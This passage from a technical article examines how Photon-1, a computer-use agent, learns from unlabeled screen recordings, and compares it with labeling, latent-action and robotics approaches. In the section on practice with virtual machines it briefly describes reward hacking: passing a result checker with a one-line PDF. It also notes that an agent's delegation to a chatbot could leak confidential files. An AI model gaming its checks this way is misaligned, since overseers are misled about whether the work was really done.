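Ordinary video prediction barely helped. Photon-1 falls somewhere between the last two rows because its differential encoder encodes changes but uses 960 tokens per frame, while VideoWorld 2 uses four codes per step.

In another test, Ren and colleagues trained the robot on only 2,000 labeled trajectories. It completed an average of 1.11 tasks in a row without pretraining, and 1.87 when it had first learned from 22,000 unlabeled recordings to predict codes for changes. Pretraining closed more than half of the gap to a model trained with ten times as many labels. Induction Labs wants the same saving in labels on a far larger scale.

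Irrelevant visual detail can still make the method fail. When the team trained the original VideoWorld on real videos of people folding paper, it never completed all seven steps in a new setting. Its codes had picked up lighting, textures and camera movement as well as the folding. VideoWorld 2 leaves the appearance of the scene to a separate video generator, and it completed all seven steps 69 percent of the time. Screen recordings have no camera shake or changing daylight, so this may be less of a problem for Photon-1, but they do contain advertisements, animations and videos playing in the corner.

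### When recordings are a poor guide to action

Different actions can produce the same next frame. This is usually harmless. If pressing Enter does the same thing as clicking Save, an agent can choose either. Confusing Save with Don't Save is more serious, because the screen looks the same after either click and the difference appears only when someone reopens the file. A context of 34 frames will rarely include both the click and the reopening. Labeled examples can teach the model the difference in common dialogs like this one, and the cursor's position distinguishes the actions in many other cases. The model is most likely to confuse actions in unusual programs that the labeled examples don't cover.

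People's goals are often missing from the screen too. Suppose half the people who log in to a bank's website want to pay a bill and half want to check their balance, and that 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second click "Payments" next. The model will give that click a probability of 50 percent, which is right for the two groups combined but too low for the first and too high for the second. After the click, the chance that the person wants to pay a bill rises to 90 percent. An agent needs to know the goal before it clicks, so the user tells it. Fine-tuning teaches Photon-1 to connect an instruction with one of the many courses of action it has learned to expect. VideoWorld's robot also received a written instruction, such as to push the red block to the right.

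Some screen changes happen without the user doing anything, such as an email arriving or a download finishing. Most of these are hard to predict, so they add to the loss without teaching the model much. They could also mislead an agent that predicts the next screen and then looks for an action to produce it. If it predicts that a message with a login code will arrive, no click will make that happen, and the agent should wait. It can learn to do so from labeled examples, as long as some of them include waiting.

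Mistakes in the recordings are the most worrying of these problems because an experiment with VideoWorld measured how much they can matter. For the human games, which made up 6.8 million of the 10 million in VideoWorld's Go training videos, Ren and colleagues had KataGo replace the players' moves with the best ones. A small version trained on the human games alone chose the best move 76 percent of the time with KataGo's corrections and 35 percent without them. KataGo also judged the test, which gave a model trained on its moves an advantage, but the drop is still large. VideoWorld's high ranking is therefore evidence that video can carry expert knowledge, but much weaker evidence of what a model can learn from watching ordinary players.

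No one can correct 18 years of screen recordings this way. Induction Labs can reply that presenters mostly know what they are doing, and that finding the right menu is far easier than finding the best move in Go. A model can also learn to tell skilled behavior from clumsy, since a recording that has gone smoothly so far will probably continue smoothly. Fine-tuning on good examples can then steer the model toward skilled behavior. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for finishing the task, whether or not it uses the method people usually do.

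### Predicting a person and acting in their place

A deeper objection would apply even if every recording were perfect. A person's actions are evidence of what the person knows, and a model trained only to predict may wrongly treat its own actions as the same kind of evidence.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that watches the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is 1/2. The paper calls this error a self-delusion.

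The mathematical fix is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which statisticians write as do(action). The model then updates its probabilities based on what happens after the action, but not on the fact that it chose that action. In the example, P(prize | box 1) is 1 because an expert opened the box, while P(prize | do(box 1)) is 1/2.

Feedback from the world doesn't always correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing, it should lower its estimate that arm 3 is the best from 20 percent to about 8. But if it treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3 is the best by six, and the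 loss divides them by only three. Its estimate rises to 33 percent, and every further losing pull doubles the odds again. In one of the simulated runs, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times out of twenty, won five times, and never tried the best arm.

A computer-use agent could go wrong in the same way. Presenters open the folder that contains the file they want, because they put it there. An agent that has no information about where the file is may open the Downloads folder and then predict that the file will be there, since people in the recordings nearly always found what they wanted in the folder they opened. Photon-1's pretraining gives it no way to avoid this mistake. The data contains no actions, so a change the agent caused looks exactly like one an expert caused.

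How much harm this does depends on how much the screen shows. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible where observations reveal the task and the expert's intentions, as they often do in software. The user's instruction states the goal, and the next screenshot shows whether the file is in the folder, which is much clearer feedback than one spin of a gambling machine. Language models can make the same error, because they learned from writers who had information the models lack, but they are still useful. The danger is greater when the agent has to act on something it can't see, such as which of two similar accounts the user meant.

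More data may help with part of the problem. Yue, Salia and colleagues studied models that learn video games by copying human players, and found that causal reasoning improves as models and datasets grow (*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, 2026). Their best model plays a variety of 3D games at a level competitive with human players. But copying players' actions requires a record of those actions, which Photon-1's pretraining lacked. Ortega and colleagues also point out that even a dataset with every possible sequence would leave out what the expert privately knew, so a shortage of data isn't the cause of the delusion.

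Their solution is to let the model act and have an expert say, at each step, what the right action would have been. This requires an expert throughout training, and they describe learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem. Photon-1's last stage of training doesn't require solving that problem. The model practices on virtual machines, where the folder it opens is its own guess, and it earns the reward only if it completes the task. Opening Downloads and assuming it is the right folder therefore stops being a good strategy, at least on the kinds of tasks for which Induction Labs has written a program to check the result.

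## Other ways to learn actions from video that does not record them

Photon-1 learned nothing about using a mouse or keyboard until after pretraining. Most other systems that learn from unlabeled video introduce actions earlier, and the most direct way is to guess the actions from the video.

### Inferring the missing labels

An inverse dynamics model infers which action turned one frame into a later one, which is often easy because the later frame shows the result. If a "K" appears in a text box, the person almost certainly pressed the K key. A fairly small set of labeled recordings can therefore train the model, which then labels a much larger collection of ordinary video. An agent learns to imitate that video as if the inferred actions had been recorded.

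OpenAI was the first to use this method at scale, training a model to play Minecraft in its 2022 paper on Video PreTraining (VPT). According to Standard Intelligence, OpenAI trained the labeler on a small amount of data from contractors, and the resulting agent played competently with only six seconds of context. That is long enough for chopping down a tree in Minecraft but too short for computer tasks like filling in a tax return, which requires figures from several minutes earlier.

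In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to desktop software. They searched YouTube for phrases such as "Excel tutorial", and when at least 80 percent of a sample from a channel looked useful, they took the whole channel. This gave them 55,000 videos, or about 10,000 hours. They then used a small detector to find the mouse cursor and kept only the stretches where one was nearly always visible, which left 7,377 hours.

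Two models did the labeling. One marked when each action started and ended and whether it was a click, a drag, a scroll, typing or a key press. The other predicted the details, such as the position of a click or the words typed. Both learned from recordings with logs of the real inputs, and the first used 154 hours of them. GPT-5 then wrote a short reason for each action, based on the screen before and after it and on what the presenter said around that time. The team processed 39,000 videos this way and got 1.52 million steps, an average of 39 per video.

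The labelers made many mistakes. The middle column below shows how many of the real actions the first model found in 23 hours of test recordings. The last column comes from a separate check of 500 of the second model's labels on YouTube videos, in which reviewers judged whether the labeled action would have produced the change on screen.

| Action | Real actions found | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
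| Scroll | 80% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 71% |
| Typing | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% |
| Key press | 8% | 36% |
| All actions | 70% | 66% |

If each label independently has a 66 percent chance of being correct, an average trajectory of 39 steps has about a one in 11 million chance of being labeled correctly throughout. The data is still useful because the agent learns from each step, so it can learn from a correct label at step 13 even if the label at step 12 is wrong. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many examples.

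The missing key presses are a bigger problem because they aren't random. The labeler detected only one in twelve, so an agent that learns from its labels will have very few examples of people pressing Enter or using a shortcut. It will probably learn to do everything with the mouse, which is slower and sometimes impossible.

Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the labeled videos and then on a smaller set of accurate human demonstrations. They tested it on OSWorld-Verified, a public set of 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, and on AgentNetBench, which checks individual steps against a list of acceptable actions.

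| Training before the human demonstrations | OSWorld-Verified tasks completed | AgentNetBench steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 64.1% |
| Half the video data | 13.3% | 68.1% |
| All the video data | 15.8% | 69.3% |

Training on the videos raised the number of OSWorld-Verified tasks completed from about 34 to about 58. The first half of the data produced well over half of the improvement on both tests, so more similar data may bring diminishing gains. Raising the limit from 20 actions to 50 improved the score of the model trained on the videos from 14.1 to 15.8 percent, while the model trained without them stayed at 9.3 percent. Lu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the length of the video trajectories, which show people working through long tasks.

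It isn't clear how much of the gain came from watching people, though. The model also learned from 1.52 million explanations by GPT-5, a far more capable model, and those explanations drew on the presenters' narration. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-5's understanding of software. Photon-1's pretraining had neither explanations nor narration, so VideoAgentTrek's results support Induction Labs' approach only indirectly.

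### Labeling at a much larger scale

Standard Intelligence used the same method to train FDM-1, its computer-use model. Contractors supplied 40,000 hours of labeled screen recordings to train the labeler, about 260 times as many as were used to train VideoAgentTrek's detector. The company then ran the labeler on its 11 million hours of video and trained FDM-1 on part of the resulting labeled video. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the contractors' time alone would have cost $800,000, more than Induction Labs' total reported funding.

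The labeler looks at a whole stretch of video with all the actions blanked out and estimates every missing action at once. It fills in the ones it is most confident about, uses them to estimate the rest, and repeats this until nothing is blank. This helps it connect a copy command to a much later paste. The open labeler from p(doom) takes in ten screenshots at a time, which cover only about two seconds, so it can't make that connection unless the paste follows almost immediately.

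FDM-1 itself learns to predict the next action from the earlier frames and actions. Its outputs are key presses, key releases, scrolls and small mouse movements. To limit the number of possible movements, Standard Intelligence sorts the horizontal and vertical parts of each movement into 49 bins, with narrow bins for small movements and wide bins for large ones. This lets FDM-1 drag a shape in a 3D modeling program, which would be very hard to learn from one frame per second.

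Standard Intelligence also tested the inferred labels by training some models on them and others on the contractors' data. The models trained on inferred labels were better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating interfaces, presumably because there were so many more of these labels. On typing and verbal tasks, they improved more slowly than the models trained on the contractors' data, which the company attributes to noise from the labeler. VideoAgentTrek's labelers were also weaker on the keyboard than on clicks and scrolls. Different teams built the two systems in different ways, so the weakness probably comes from the recordings, which show the effects of a key press but seldom show the key press itself.

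A few videos show the person's actions on screen. Some gamers display a picture of their controller in the corner, with each button lighting up as they press it. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a game-playing model whose developers read the actions from these overlays. With a fixed amount of further training, the model succeeded up to 52 percent more often (in relative terms) than one that started from scratch. Some software tutorials display keystrokes in the same way, so Photon-1's recordings probably contain a small number of action labels as images.

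### Learning a code for each action

Another approach is to let the model invent its own labels. A latent action is a learned code for what changed between two frames, like the codes that VideoWorld used for Go moves. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, trained two networks together to find such codes. An inverse dynamics model g looks at the current frame s(t) and the next frame s(t+1) and produces a code z(t). A forward model p then tries to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Training lowers the error:

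L = | s(t+1) − p(s(0), …, s(t), z(t)) |, where z(t) = g(s(t), s(t+1))

The frames here are compressed representations from a frozen V-JEPA 2 model. The networks are given no action labels. The code has to supply whatever the earlier frames don't reveal, which in a video of a person at a desk is mostly what the person does next.

As in VideoWorld, the code must be unable to hold the whole next frame, or the networks could just copy it. Garrido and colleagues compared three ways to limit what the code can hold. One adds random noise to the code, so fine details get lost. Another pushes most of the code's 128 numbers toward zero. The third, vector quantization, was the most common in earlier work and forces the model to choose from a fixed list of codes.

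The fixed list worked worst on ordinary internet video. When a man walked into a room, the models with continuous codes reproduced him fairly well, while the model with discrete codes produced a vague blob. Enlarging the list to as many as 32,768 entries didn't solve the problem. *CLAW* (2026) also argues for continuous codes but limits them differently, using adversarial training to remove information about the future frame.

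Photon-1's encoder also uses discrete codes, but this isn't a reason to doubt it. A latent action has to summarize a change in very little space, while Photon-1 uses 960 tokens for every frame. Actions on a computer are also simpler than those in internet video. Discrete codes did nearly as well as continuous ones in Garrido and colleagues' tests with a robot arm and a moving camera, where the range of actions was narrow.

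To test whether the model was copying the next frame into its code, the team joined unrelated videos so that the scene changed abruptly. Copying would have kept the prediction error low at the cut, but the error at least doubled for every type of code. The codes also worked on new videos. When the team applied the codes from a video of a man walking left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left.

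The ball example also shows a limitation of the codes, which describe movement at a certain place in the picture rather than what a person intended. In another test, the team applied the codes for a walking man to a video of two people, and only the person closest to where the man had been in the picture started to walk. On a computer, a code like this might mean "a box opens near the top left", which would be the File menu in one program and something else in another.

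Latent actions also pick up changes that no one in the video caused. Garrido and colleagues warn about leaves moving in the wind, and incoming messages would cause the same problem on a computer.

An agent still needs a way to convert its codes to real actions and back. For the robot arm, Garrido and colleagues trained a small network on labeled recordings to turn a real movement into the matching code. They could then use the model to plan. They tried 300 random sequences of movements in the model, kept the 10 that ended closest to a picture of the goal, and generated new sequences similar to those, repeating this process 15 times. The table shows how far the planned movements ended up from the recorded ones.

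| World model | Actions in its main training | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Latent actions with a little noise | Learned from internet video | 0.10 m |
| Latent actions from a fixed list | Learned from internet video | 0.14 m |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Real robot actions | 0.15 m |
| The best comparison model | Real robot actions | 0.05 m |
| Latent actions with a lot of noise | Learned from internet video | 0.49 m |

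A model whose main training used only internet video planned better than V-JEPA 2-AC, which had learned from real robot actions, but its error was twice that of the best model trained with real actions. Each plan in the test covered only three steps, less than a second of movement, and the team compared the plans with recordings instead of running them on a robot. The model's errors would build up over a computer task, which can last dozens of steps.

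Photon-1 has no separate code for actions, because its probabilities for the next frame already account for the person's choice. Induction Labs therefore doesn't have to decide how much information an action code should hold, a setting that changed the error in the table nearly fivefold. The disadvantage is that the pretrained Photon-1 can only continue the recording, whereas a latent action model can predict what would happen next for any code it is given.

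### Labeling a small part of the video

If a developer can record the actions for some of the video, the model can learn from the labeled and unlabeled video together. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that Google DeepMind trained this way. In one experiment, its world model learned from 2,541 hours of video, but the developers supplied the actions for only 100 of those hours. The model learns how Minecraft looks and behaves from the unlabeled video, and it learns what each button does from the labeled video.

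The main risk is that the model learns what the buttons do only in the places where it saw them labeled. To test this, the developers supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary world, the Overworld. The model also saw video of the game's two other worlds, the Nether and the End, but without actions. When it had to predict the effects of actions there, it reached about 76 percent of the fully labeled model's score on a measure of pixel accuracy and 80 percent on a measure of visual structure. (The pixel measure is logarithmic, so 76 percent of the score doesn't mean 76 percent as accurate.)

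That is encouraging for Photon-1, which also has to apply what it learns from labeled examples to programs those examples don't cover. But moving and digging work the same way in all three of Minecraft's worlds, whereas in software the same input can do very different things. Pressing Enter starts a new line in a document, sends the message in many chat programs, and confirms a deletion in a dialog box.

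Dreamer 4 also trains its agent inside the world model, where the agent tries out actions and learns from predicted rewards without playing the real game. Photon-1 instead practices on live virtual machines, which are slower, cost more, and need a program to check each task. But a real Linux desktop always responds correctly, whereas an agent practicing on predictions would learn a bad habit if the world model were wrong about a dialog box.

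### What robots have gained from video

Robotics researchers have tested video pretraining more carefully than anyone has for computer use, because they can compare models with and without it on the same robot tasks. Many now build world-action models, which predict both future video and the robot's movements.

In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) further trained Wan2.2, an open video generator with 5 billion parameters, on video of robots and people handling objects. They report using 14,640 hours of video without action labels and training for 14 days on 32 Nvidia B200 chips. That is about 10,750 chip-hours, roughly a third of Photon-1's total, but on newer chips.

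They then taught the model to act, using labeled demonstrations, and compared it with a version that had not been trained on the extra video. On LIBERO-Long, a set of long tasks for a simulated robot arm, the model succeeded 97.8 percent of the time and the other version 68.4 percent.

The result only partly supports Photon-1's approach. The version that scored 68.4 percent had also learned from a huge amount of general video, so the comparison is between general video alone and general video plus relevant video. It does suggest that Induction Labs was right to filter for screen recordings instead of training on everything in its index. Yu and colleagues also changed the model during the extra training so that it predicted video in chronological order, and they don't separate the effect of this change from that of the new data.

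Another of their experiments is closer to how Photon-1 works. A video model predicted what should happen, and a separate inverse dynamics model turned the prediction into movements. The team then adapted the video model to four new tasks without changing the inverse dynamics model. They compared versions that received only the current moment and the predicted video to versions that also received the instruction and earlier frames.

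| What the inverse dynamics model saw | What it learned from | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the instruction | Successful demonstrations | 97.8% | 44.5% |
| Everything, including the instruction | Demonstrations and other actions | 92.2% | 47.0% |
| Only the current moment and the prediction | Successful demonstrations | 25.8% | 21.5% |
| Only the current moment and the prediction | Demonstrations and other actions | 94.4% | 84.0% |

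The "other actions" came from returning the simulator to a moment in a demonstration and trying something different, whether or not it helped with the task. They greatly improved the model with the narrower view. It scored 84.0 percent on the new tasks, not far below the 93.0 percent scored by a system that had also learned the movements for those tasks.

A model that sees the instruction can apparently do the original tasks by learning which movements usually go with which instruction. This stops working when the task changes, and the version in the first row failed every attempt at two of the four new tasks. A model that sees only the states before and after has to learn what each movement does, and successful demonstrations don't vary enough to teach it that.

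Photon-1 could have the same weakness because, like the models in the first two rows, it has the user's instruction and the earlier frames in its context when it chooses an action. If its labeled trajectories show mostly successful work, it may learn that a request to export a file usually goes with a click near the top left, instead of learning what the click does. Practice on virtual machines should help, since the model's own failed attempts add the variety that those trajectories lack. A developer could also collect varied data very cheaply by restoring a saved virtual machine many times and trying a different click each time.

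The order of the predictions mattered much less. Yu and colleagues tried predicting the video first (as Photon-1 does), the action first, both together, and each independently. Predicting the video first did best, averaging 98.6 percent over four sets of tasks, but the worst order still reached 96.8 percent.

A separate project, also called *OpenWAM* (2026), found that its model coped poorly when the camera moved or the picture became noisy, and attributed much of this to pretraining video with too few kinds of single-arm robots, scenes and viewpoints. For a computer-use agent, the equivalent of a new camera angle would be a dark theme, a different screen size or an unfamiliar version of Windows. Photon-1's 2 million recordings probably cover these well, since many different people made them.

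Runway, a company that develops video generators, has tested whether the training video needs to show robots. Its *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares models that learned from ordinary web video with models that learned from video of robots under human control. After further training on a robot task, the first group placed objects an average of 16.1 centimeters from the target and the second 16.0, a difference well within the margin of error. This is encouraging for training on web video, but an error of 16 centimeters is large for a robot that has to put a cup on a saucer, and the two methods may look equal because neither works very well yet.

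The finished model did better. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that it completed 46.2 percent of attempts on RoboLab-120, a benchmark from Nvidia, compared with 42.9 percent for the next model Runway lists. After fine-tuning on a robot absent from its training data, it succeeded 80.0 percent of the time, compared with 52.4 percent for the robot's original control model. The models in these comparisons differ in size, design and data, so the scores are weak evidence of how much the video contributed.

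### Which costs Photon-1 avoids and which it postpones

The table compares the main systems. It gives token rates only for the ones that work on computer screens.

| System | Video | Labeled data | When actions enter | Tokens per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAgentTrek | 7,377 hours after filtering | 154 hours for the detector, plus human demonstrations | Before the main training, as guesses | About 1,000 on average |
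| FDM-1 | Part of 11 million hours | 40,000 hours | Before the main training, as guesses | About 140 to 170 |
| Garrido and colleagues' latent actions | About 34,000 hours of short clips | Robot recordings for a small converter | During training, as learned codes | – |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | 100 of those hours | During training, for the labeled part | – |
| Yu and colleagues' OpenWAM | 14,640 hours | Robot demonstrations | After video pretraining | – |
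| Photon-1 | About 160,000 hours | Fewer than 35,000 trajectories | After video pretraining | 960 |

(The rate for VideoAgentTrek spreads its 26 billion training tokens over all the filtered video. The model actually saw screenshots and text for each action, not a steady stream of frames.)

Training Photon-1 doesn't require building a labeler or running it on every recording. VideoAgentTrek found about 206 actions per hour of video. At that rate, Photon-1's recordings would contain about 33 million actions, each needing a label and, in VideoAgentTrek's method, an explanation from GPT-5. Photon-1 also avoids learning a labeler's mistakes. If a labeler misses most key presses, an agent trained on its labels will learn that people rarely press keys. Photon-1 trains on video that shows the effects of those key presses, so it can learn to predict the effects even though it hasn't yet learned what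 caused them.

However, Photon-1 has to predict far more than FDM-1 does. FDM-1 takes video tokens as input but only has to predict actions, so its encoder can compress each frame into about five tokens. Photon-1 has to predict all 960 tokens of every frame, including those that represent wallpaper and advertisements. It processes one-thirtieth as many frames per second as FDM-1 but uses about six times as many tokens. Induction Labs therefore uses much of the computation it saved on labeling to predict what the screen looks like.

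Photon-1 still has to learn later, from its labeled trajectories and from practice, how changes on the screen relate to the mouse and keyboard. Before then, it has had no exposure to anything that sampling one frame per second misses. FDM-1 starts with millions of imperfect examples of both.

A developer could also combine the two methods. Labelers are fairly reliable for clicks and scrolling, so the developer could add their most confident guesses to the training data as extra tokens between the frames, and add nothing where the labeler is unsure. The model would still learn to expect the effects of key presses from the frames alone, but it would start learning to use the mouse earlier. The labeler would only need to be good at identifying clicks and scrolling, which are the easiest actions to label.

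## From predicted frames to clicks and keystrokes

At the end of pretraining, Photon-1 could continue a screen recording but couldn't press a key, because it could only output tokens that encoded parts of a frame. Fine-tuning on fewer than 35,000 trajectories taught it to use new tokens for computer actions and to follow instructions.

### Learning the action tokens

A transformer's vector for a new token usually starts as random numbers. Fine-tuning then works much like pretraining, except that the model predicts the recorded action token from the instruction and the screens so far. After many examples in which a click opened a menu, the click token becomes likely whenever the model predicts that a menu will open.

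A click also needs a position. A separate token for every pixel of a full-HD screen would add 2 million tokens, most of which would hardly ever appear in the trajectories. A common solution is to use one token for the horizontal position and another for the vertical, with perhaps 1,000 possible values each. The model then needs only 2,000 position tokens, and each appears often in the trajectories.

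The fine-tuning set is small only compared with the pretraining data. If its 35,000 trajectories average forty actions each, they contain 1.4 million actions, close to the 1.52 million steps that VideoAgentTrek's labelers extracted from YouTube. Their screens would total about 1.3 billion tokens, or a quarter of 1 percent of Photon-1's pretraining data.

Induction Labs hasn't said who or what produced the trajectories, how it divided actions into tokens, or in what form instructions reach the model. The origin of the trajectories matters most. If each took five minutes, people could have recorded them all in about 2,900 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $58,000, which even a tiny company could afford. A stronger AI model could have produced them for less, but then some of Photon-1's skill would have come from a model trained on text rather than from watching people.

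### Reading instructions without training on text

If instructions arrive as ordinary text tokens, Photon-1 has to learn what those tokens mean during fine-tuning. At 20 words each, 35,000 instructions contain 700,000 words, which is too few to train a language model from scratch. Photon-1's training video shows the word "Export" in many menus, but the model would still have to learn that a new text token refers to the same thing as the picture of the word.

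Induction Labs could avoid this problem by drawing the instruction as an image and running it through the encoder, like anything else on the screen. In the recordings, people often type a request into a search box and get relevant results, so Photon-1 should already have learned to connect written requests with results during pretraining. A simple test would use an instruction with a word that is common in menus but absent from the trajectories, such as "transpose". If Photon-1 found the right command, it would have to be using what it learned from the recordings.

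### One step, from screenshot to click

Suppose the user asks Photon-1 to export an open report as a PDF. The encoder turns the screenshot into tokens, which join the instruction and the earlier screens in the model's context. Photon-1 first predicts the state of the next frame, which probably has the File menu open. It then outputs the tokens for a click on "File". After the click, the loop repeats with a new screenshot.

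In symbols, the model makes two draws:

ẑ ~ P(next frame | history, instruction)

a ~ P(action | history, instruction, ẑ)

Here ẑ is the predicted frame, a is the action, and "~" means "is sampled from". The second draw is the same inverse dynamics problem that VideoAgentTrek's labelers solve, except that they use the actual later frame and Photon-1 uses its own prediction.

Always choosing the most likely next frame can lead to the wrong action. Suppose that at some point 40 percent of people open a bookmark and 60 percent click Search, and that the search page shows one of two advertisements, equally often. The bookmarked page is the most likely next frame, at 40 percent, because each version of the search page has only a 30 percent chance. A model that always chose the most likely frame would open the bookmark, although most people click Search. A model that picks frames at random, in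 proportion to their probabilities, would click Search 60 percent of the time.

Predicting a frame before every action also takes time. If Photon-1 generates all 960 tokens, each action takes nearly ten seconds at 100 tokens per second. Induction Labs was aiming for one-second actions in 2025, which would require about 1,000 tokens per second. The predictions also take up context. Unless the software deletes each one after use, every step adds both a real frame and a predicted one, so the 32K-token context from pretraining holds only 17 steps.

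### When no action leads to the predicted screen

The main weakness of this method is that Photon-1 may predict a plausible screen that it has no way to reach. Bayes' rule shows what goes wrong:

P(action | history, next frame) ∝ P(action | history) × P(next frame | history, action)

The second factor is the probability that an action produces the predicted frame. If no action can produce it, this factor is zero for every action, and the rule gives no answer. A neural network still outputs something, but the output may not be sensible.

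The recordings encourage the model to predict screens that an agent can't reach with its next action. A presenter who has already logged in may cut from the login page to the inbox, but an agent without the password can't get there. The keyframe filter may also have removed frames between two steps, so the predicted screen could be several actions away. Fine-tuning should correct much of this if the trajectories show the screen after every action, because the model would then learn to predict the screen one action ahead.

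Robotics researchers have run into a similar problem. In *From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize two common ways of controlling a robot with predicted video. Some systems give the predicted frames to the network that controls the arm, which must then infer by itself how changes in the picture translate into movement. Others convert the video directly into movements, so every error in the video becomes an error in movement, and these build up. In both cases, developers trained the video generator to make realistic pictures, which may not clearly show why an object moved.

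Their remedy, MoLA, puts three inverse dynamics models between the video generator and the robot. Each compares the current frame with a predicted one and produces a short code for what changed. One specializes in motion, one in depth and one in which objects are where, because each is trained to produce codes that help rebuild both the later frame and a map of that frame's motion, depth or objects. A final network turns the codes and the predicted frames into arm movements.

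Li and colleagues tested MoLA on CALVIN, a benchmark where a simulated robot attempts five consecutive tasks in a room it hasn't trained in.

| What the control network receives | Completed the first task | Completed all five | Average number completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted frames only | 95.9% | 72.8% | 4.24 |
| With codes for objects | 95.4% | 76.8% | 4.31 |
| With codes for depth | 96.4% | 77.4% | 4.35 |
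| With codes for motion | 95.6% | 79.2% | 4.39 |
| With all three | 98.5% | 82.6% | 4.55 |

The codes barely mattered on the first task but helped a good deal over five tasks, which is encouraging for computer use, where tasks are long. The predictions themselves also contributed, since performance fell when the team replaced the predicted frame with a copy of the current one.

Whether predicting video is the best way to control a robot is less clear. On a real arm, MoLA succeeded 73 percent of the time and an earlier system that uses predicted frames directly succeeded 62 percent. But π0.5, a company's model that goes straight from camera images and an instruction to movements, reached 77.5 percent. (With about 200 attempts per system, the gap between MoLA and π0.5 could easily be chance.)

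Photon-1 avoids part of this criticism. It predicts codes for changes instead of realistic pictures, and a single network both makes the predictions and chooses the actions. That network also has the real screen in its context, so it can learn to ignore a bad prediction. Li and colleagues found that their inverse dynamics models worked better when training continued alongside the control network than when the models were frozen. Photon-1's reinforcement learning could have a similar benefit by adjusting predictions and actions together.

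### Practice on virtual machines

Induction Labs ran the reinforcement learning on Linux virtual machines with five desktop environments: LXQt, Xfce, MATE, GNOME and Plasma. A desktop environment is the software that draws the windows, menus and taskbar. The same settings page can look different and be in a different place in each one, so the model can't succeed everywhere by memorizing positions. Most software tutorials presumably show Windows or macOS, though, and the reinforcement learning included neither.

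Each machine had a Google account, which let the model practice on web applications that require a login. The attempts ran in real time, so pages kept loading and notifications kept arriving while the model chose its next action. An agent trained this way can learn to wait for a slow page. It could hardly learn this from the recordings, because the company had removed their still frames.

A program checked the result of each attempt. For the PDF task, it might look for a PDF in the right folder and search it for the report's title. This takes little compute and is consistent, but the model learns to do whatever passes the check, which might include saving a one-line document with the right title. Some requests are also hard to check this way. For example, no simple program can determine whether a slide looks better than it did before.

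The usual training method compares several attempts at the same task. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training raises the probability of the actions in successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in failed ones, in proportion to these differences. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. This happens in 92 percent of groups of eight (0.99⁸) for an agent that succeeds 1 percent of the time, but in only 17 percent for one that succeeds 20 percent of the time.

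A model that clicked at random would almost never export a PDF, so it would have no successes to learn from. Pretraining and fine-tuning have to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally before practice can improve it.

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues point out in *ECHO* that failed attempts still contain useful information for agents that type commands into a terminal (a text-only window). The terminal's output after a failed command shows what the command does, but the standard method trains only on the agent's own actions. *ECHO* adds a loss for predicting that output. The same idea would suit Photon-1 well, since it already learns from the next screen. If it clicked the wrong menu, it could still learn what that menu contains.

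### Why Photon-1 asks a chatbot for help

The virtual machines also included Induction Labs' own copy of ChatGPT, which had no request limit. After reinforcement learning, Photon-1 used it to draft documents and to answer questions that required factual knowledge. The company presents this as a human habit that the model learned from video. Many people have posted recordings of themselves using ChatGPT, so the training video probably included examples.

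Reward could also explain the behavior. Photon-1 had no language-model training and probably knows few facts, so asking a chatbot is a good strategy for a task that needs a paragraph about the French Revolution, and the virtual machines gave it free access to one. Any agent that tried this would earn more reward and so do it more often, even if it had never watched a person do so.

But an agent has to try something before reward can reinforce it. To use the chatbot, it has to open it, type a sensible question, wait for the answer and copy it to the right place. Random clicking would almost never produce that sequence. If 1 percent of early attempts included it and each round of training doubled the odds, more than half would include it after seven rounds. If the starting probability were one in a billion, the model would probably never discover it.

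So most likely, the model already had some tendency to use the chatbot and reward strengthened it. The tendency could have come from the recordings, but it could equally have come from the labeled trajectories, if some of them showed a person or another model using a chatbot. Induction Labs could settle this by checking those trajectories and counting how often Photon-1 opened the chatbot before reinforcement learning began. The company could also put a tool that appears in no recording on the machines and see whether the model learns to use it just as quickly.

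The finding also complicates the description of Photon-1 as a model that learned from video. When it delegates a draft, someone else's language model does the writing, so for these tasks the finished agent depends on the text that model was trained on. Delegating would also be risky outside the company's test machines, because an agent that pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot shares it with whoever runs the chatbot.

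### Measuring what each stage contributes

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. Four ablations would help explain where Photon-1's skill at using a computer comes from.

| Version to train | What a comparison with Photon-1 would measure |
|---|---|
| Random starting parameters, followed by the same fine-tuning and practice | The total benefit of video pretraining |
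| Pretraining on the same frames, one at a time and in random order | The benefit of seeing what people do next, apart from learning to recognize what is on a screen |
| No reinforcement learning | The benefit of practice |
| Actions without a predicted frame | The benefit of predicting first |

Pretraining on frames in random order would be the most informative. A network that has learned to recognize buttons and text will learn to use a mouse much faster than one that hasn't, even if it hasn't learned what people do with them. If this version performed nearly as well as Photon-1, most of the benefit would come from learning to read screens, and the implicit policy would matter little. This test would also take the most compute of the four, because it would require repeating the pretraining run.

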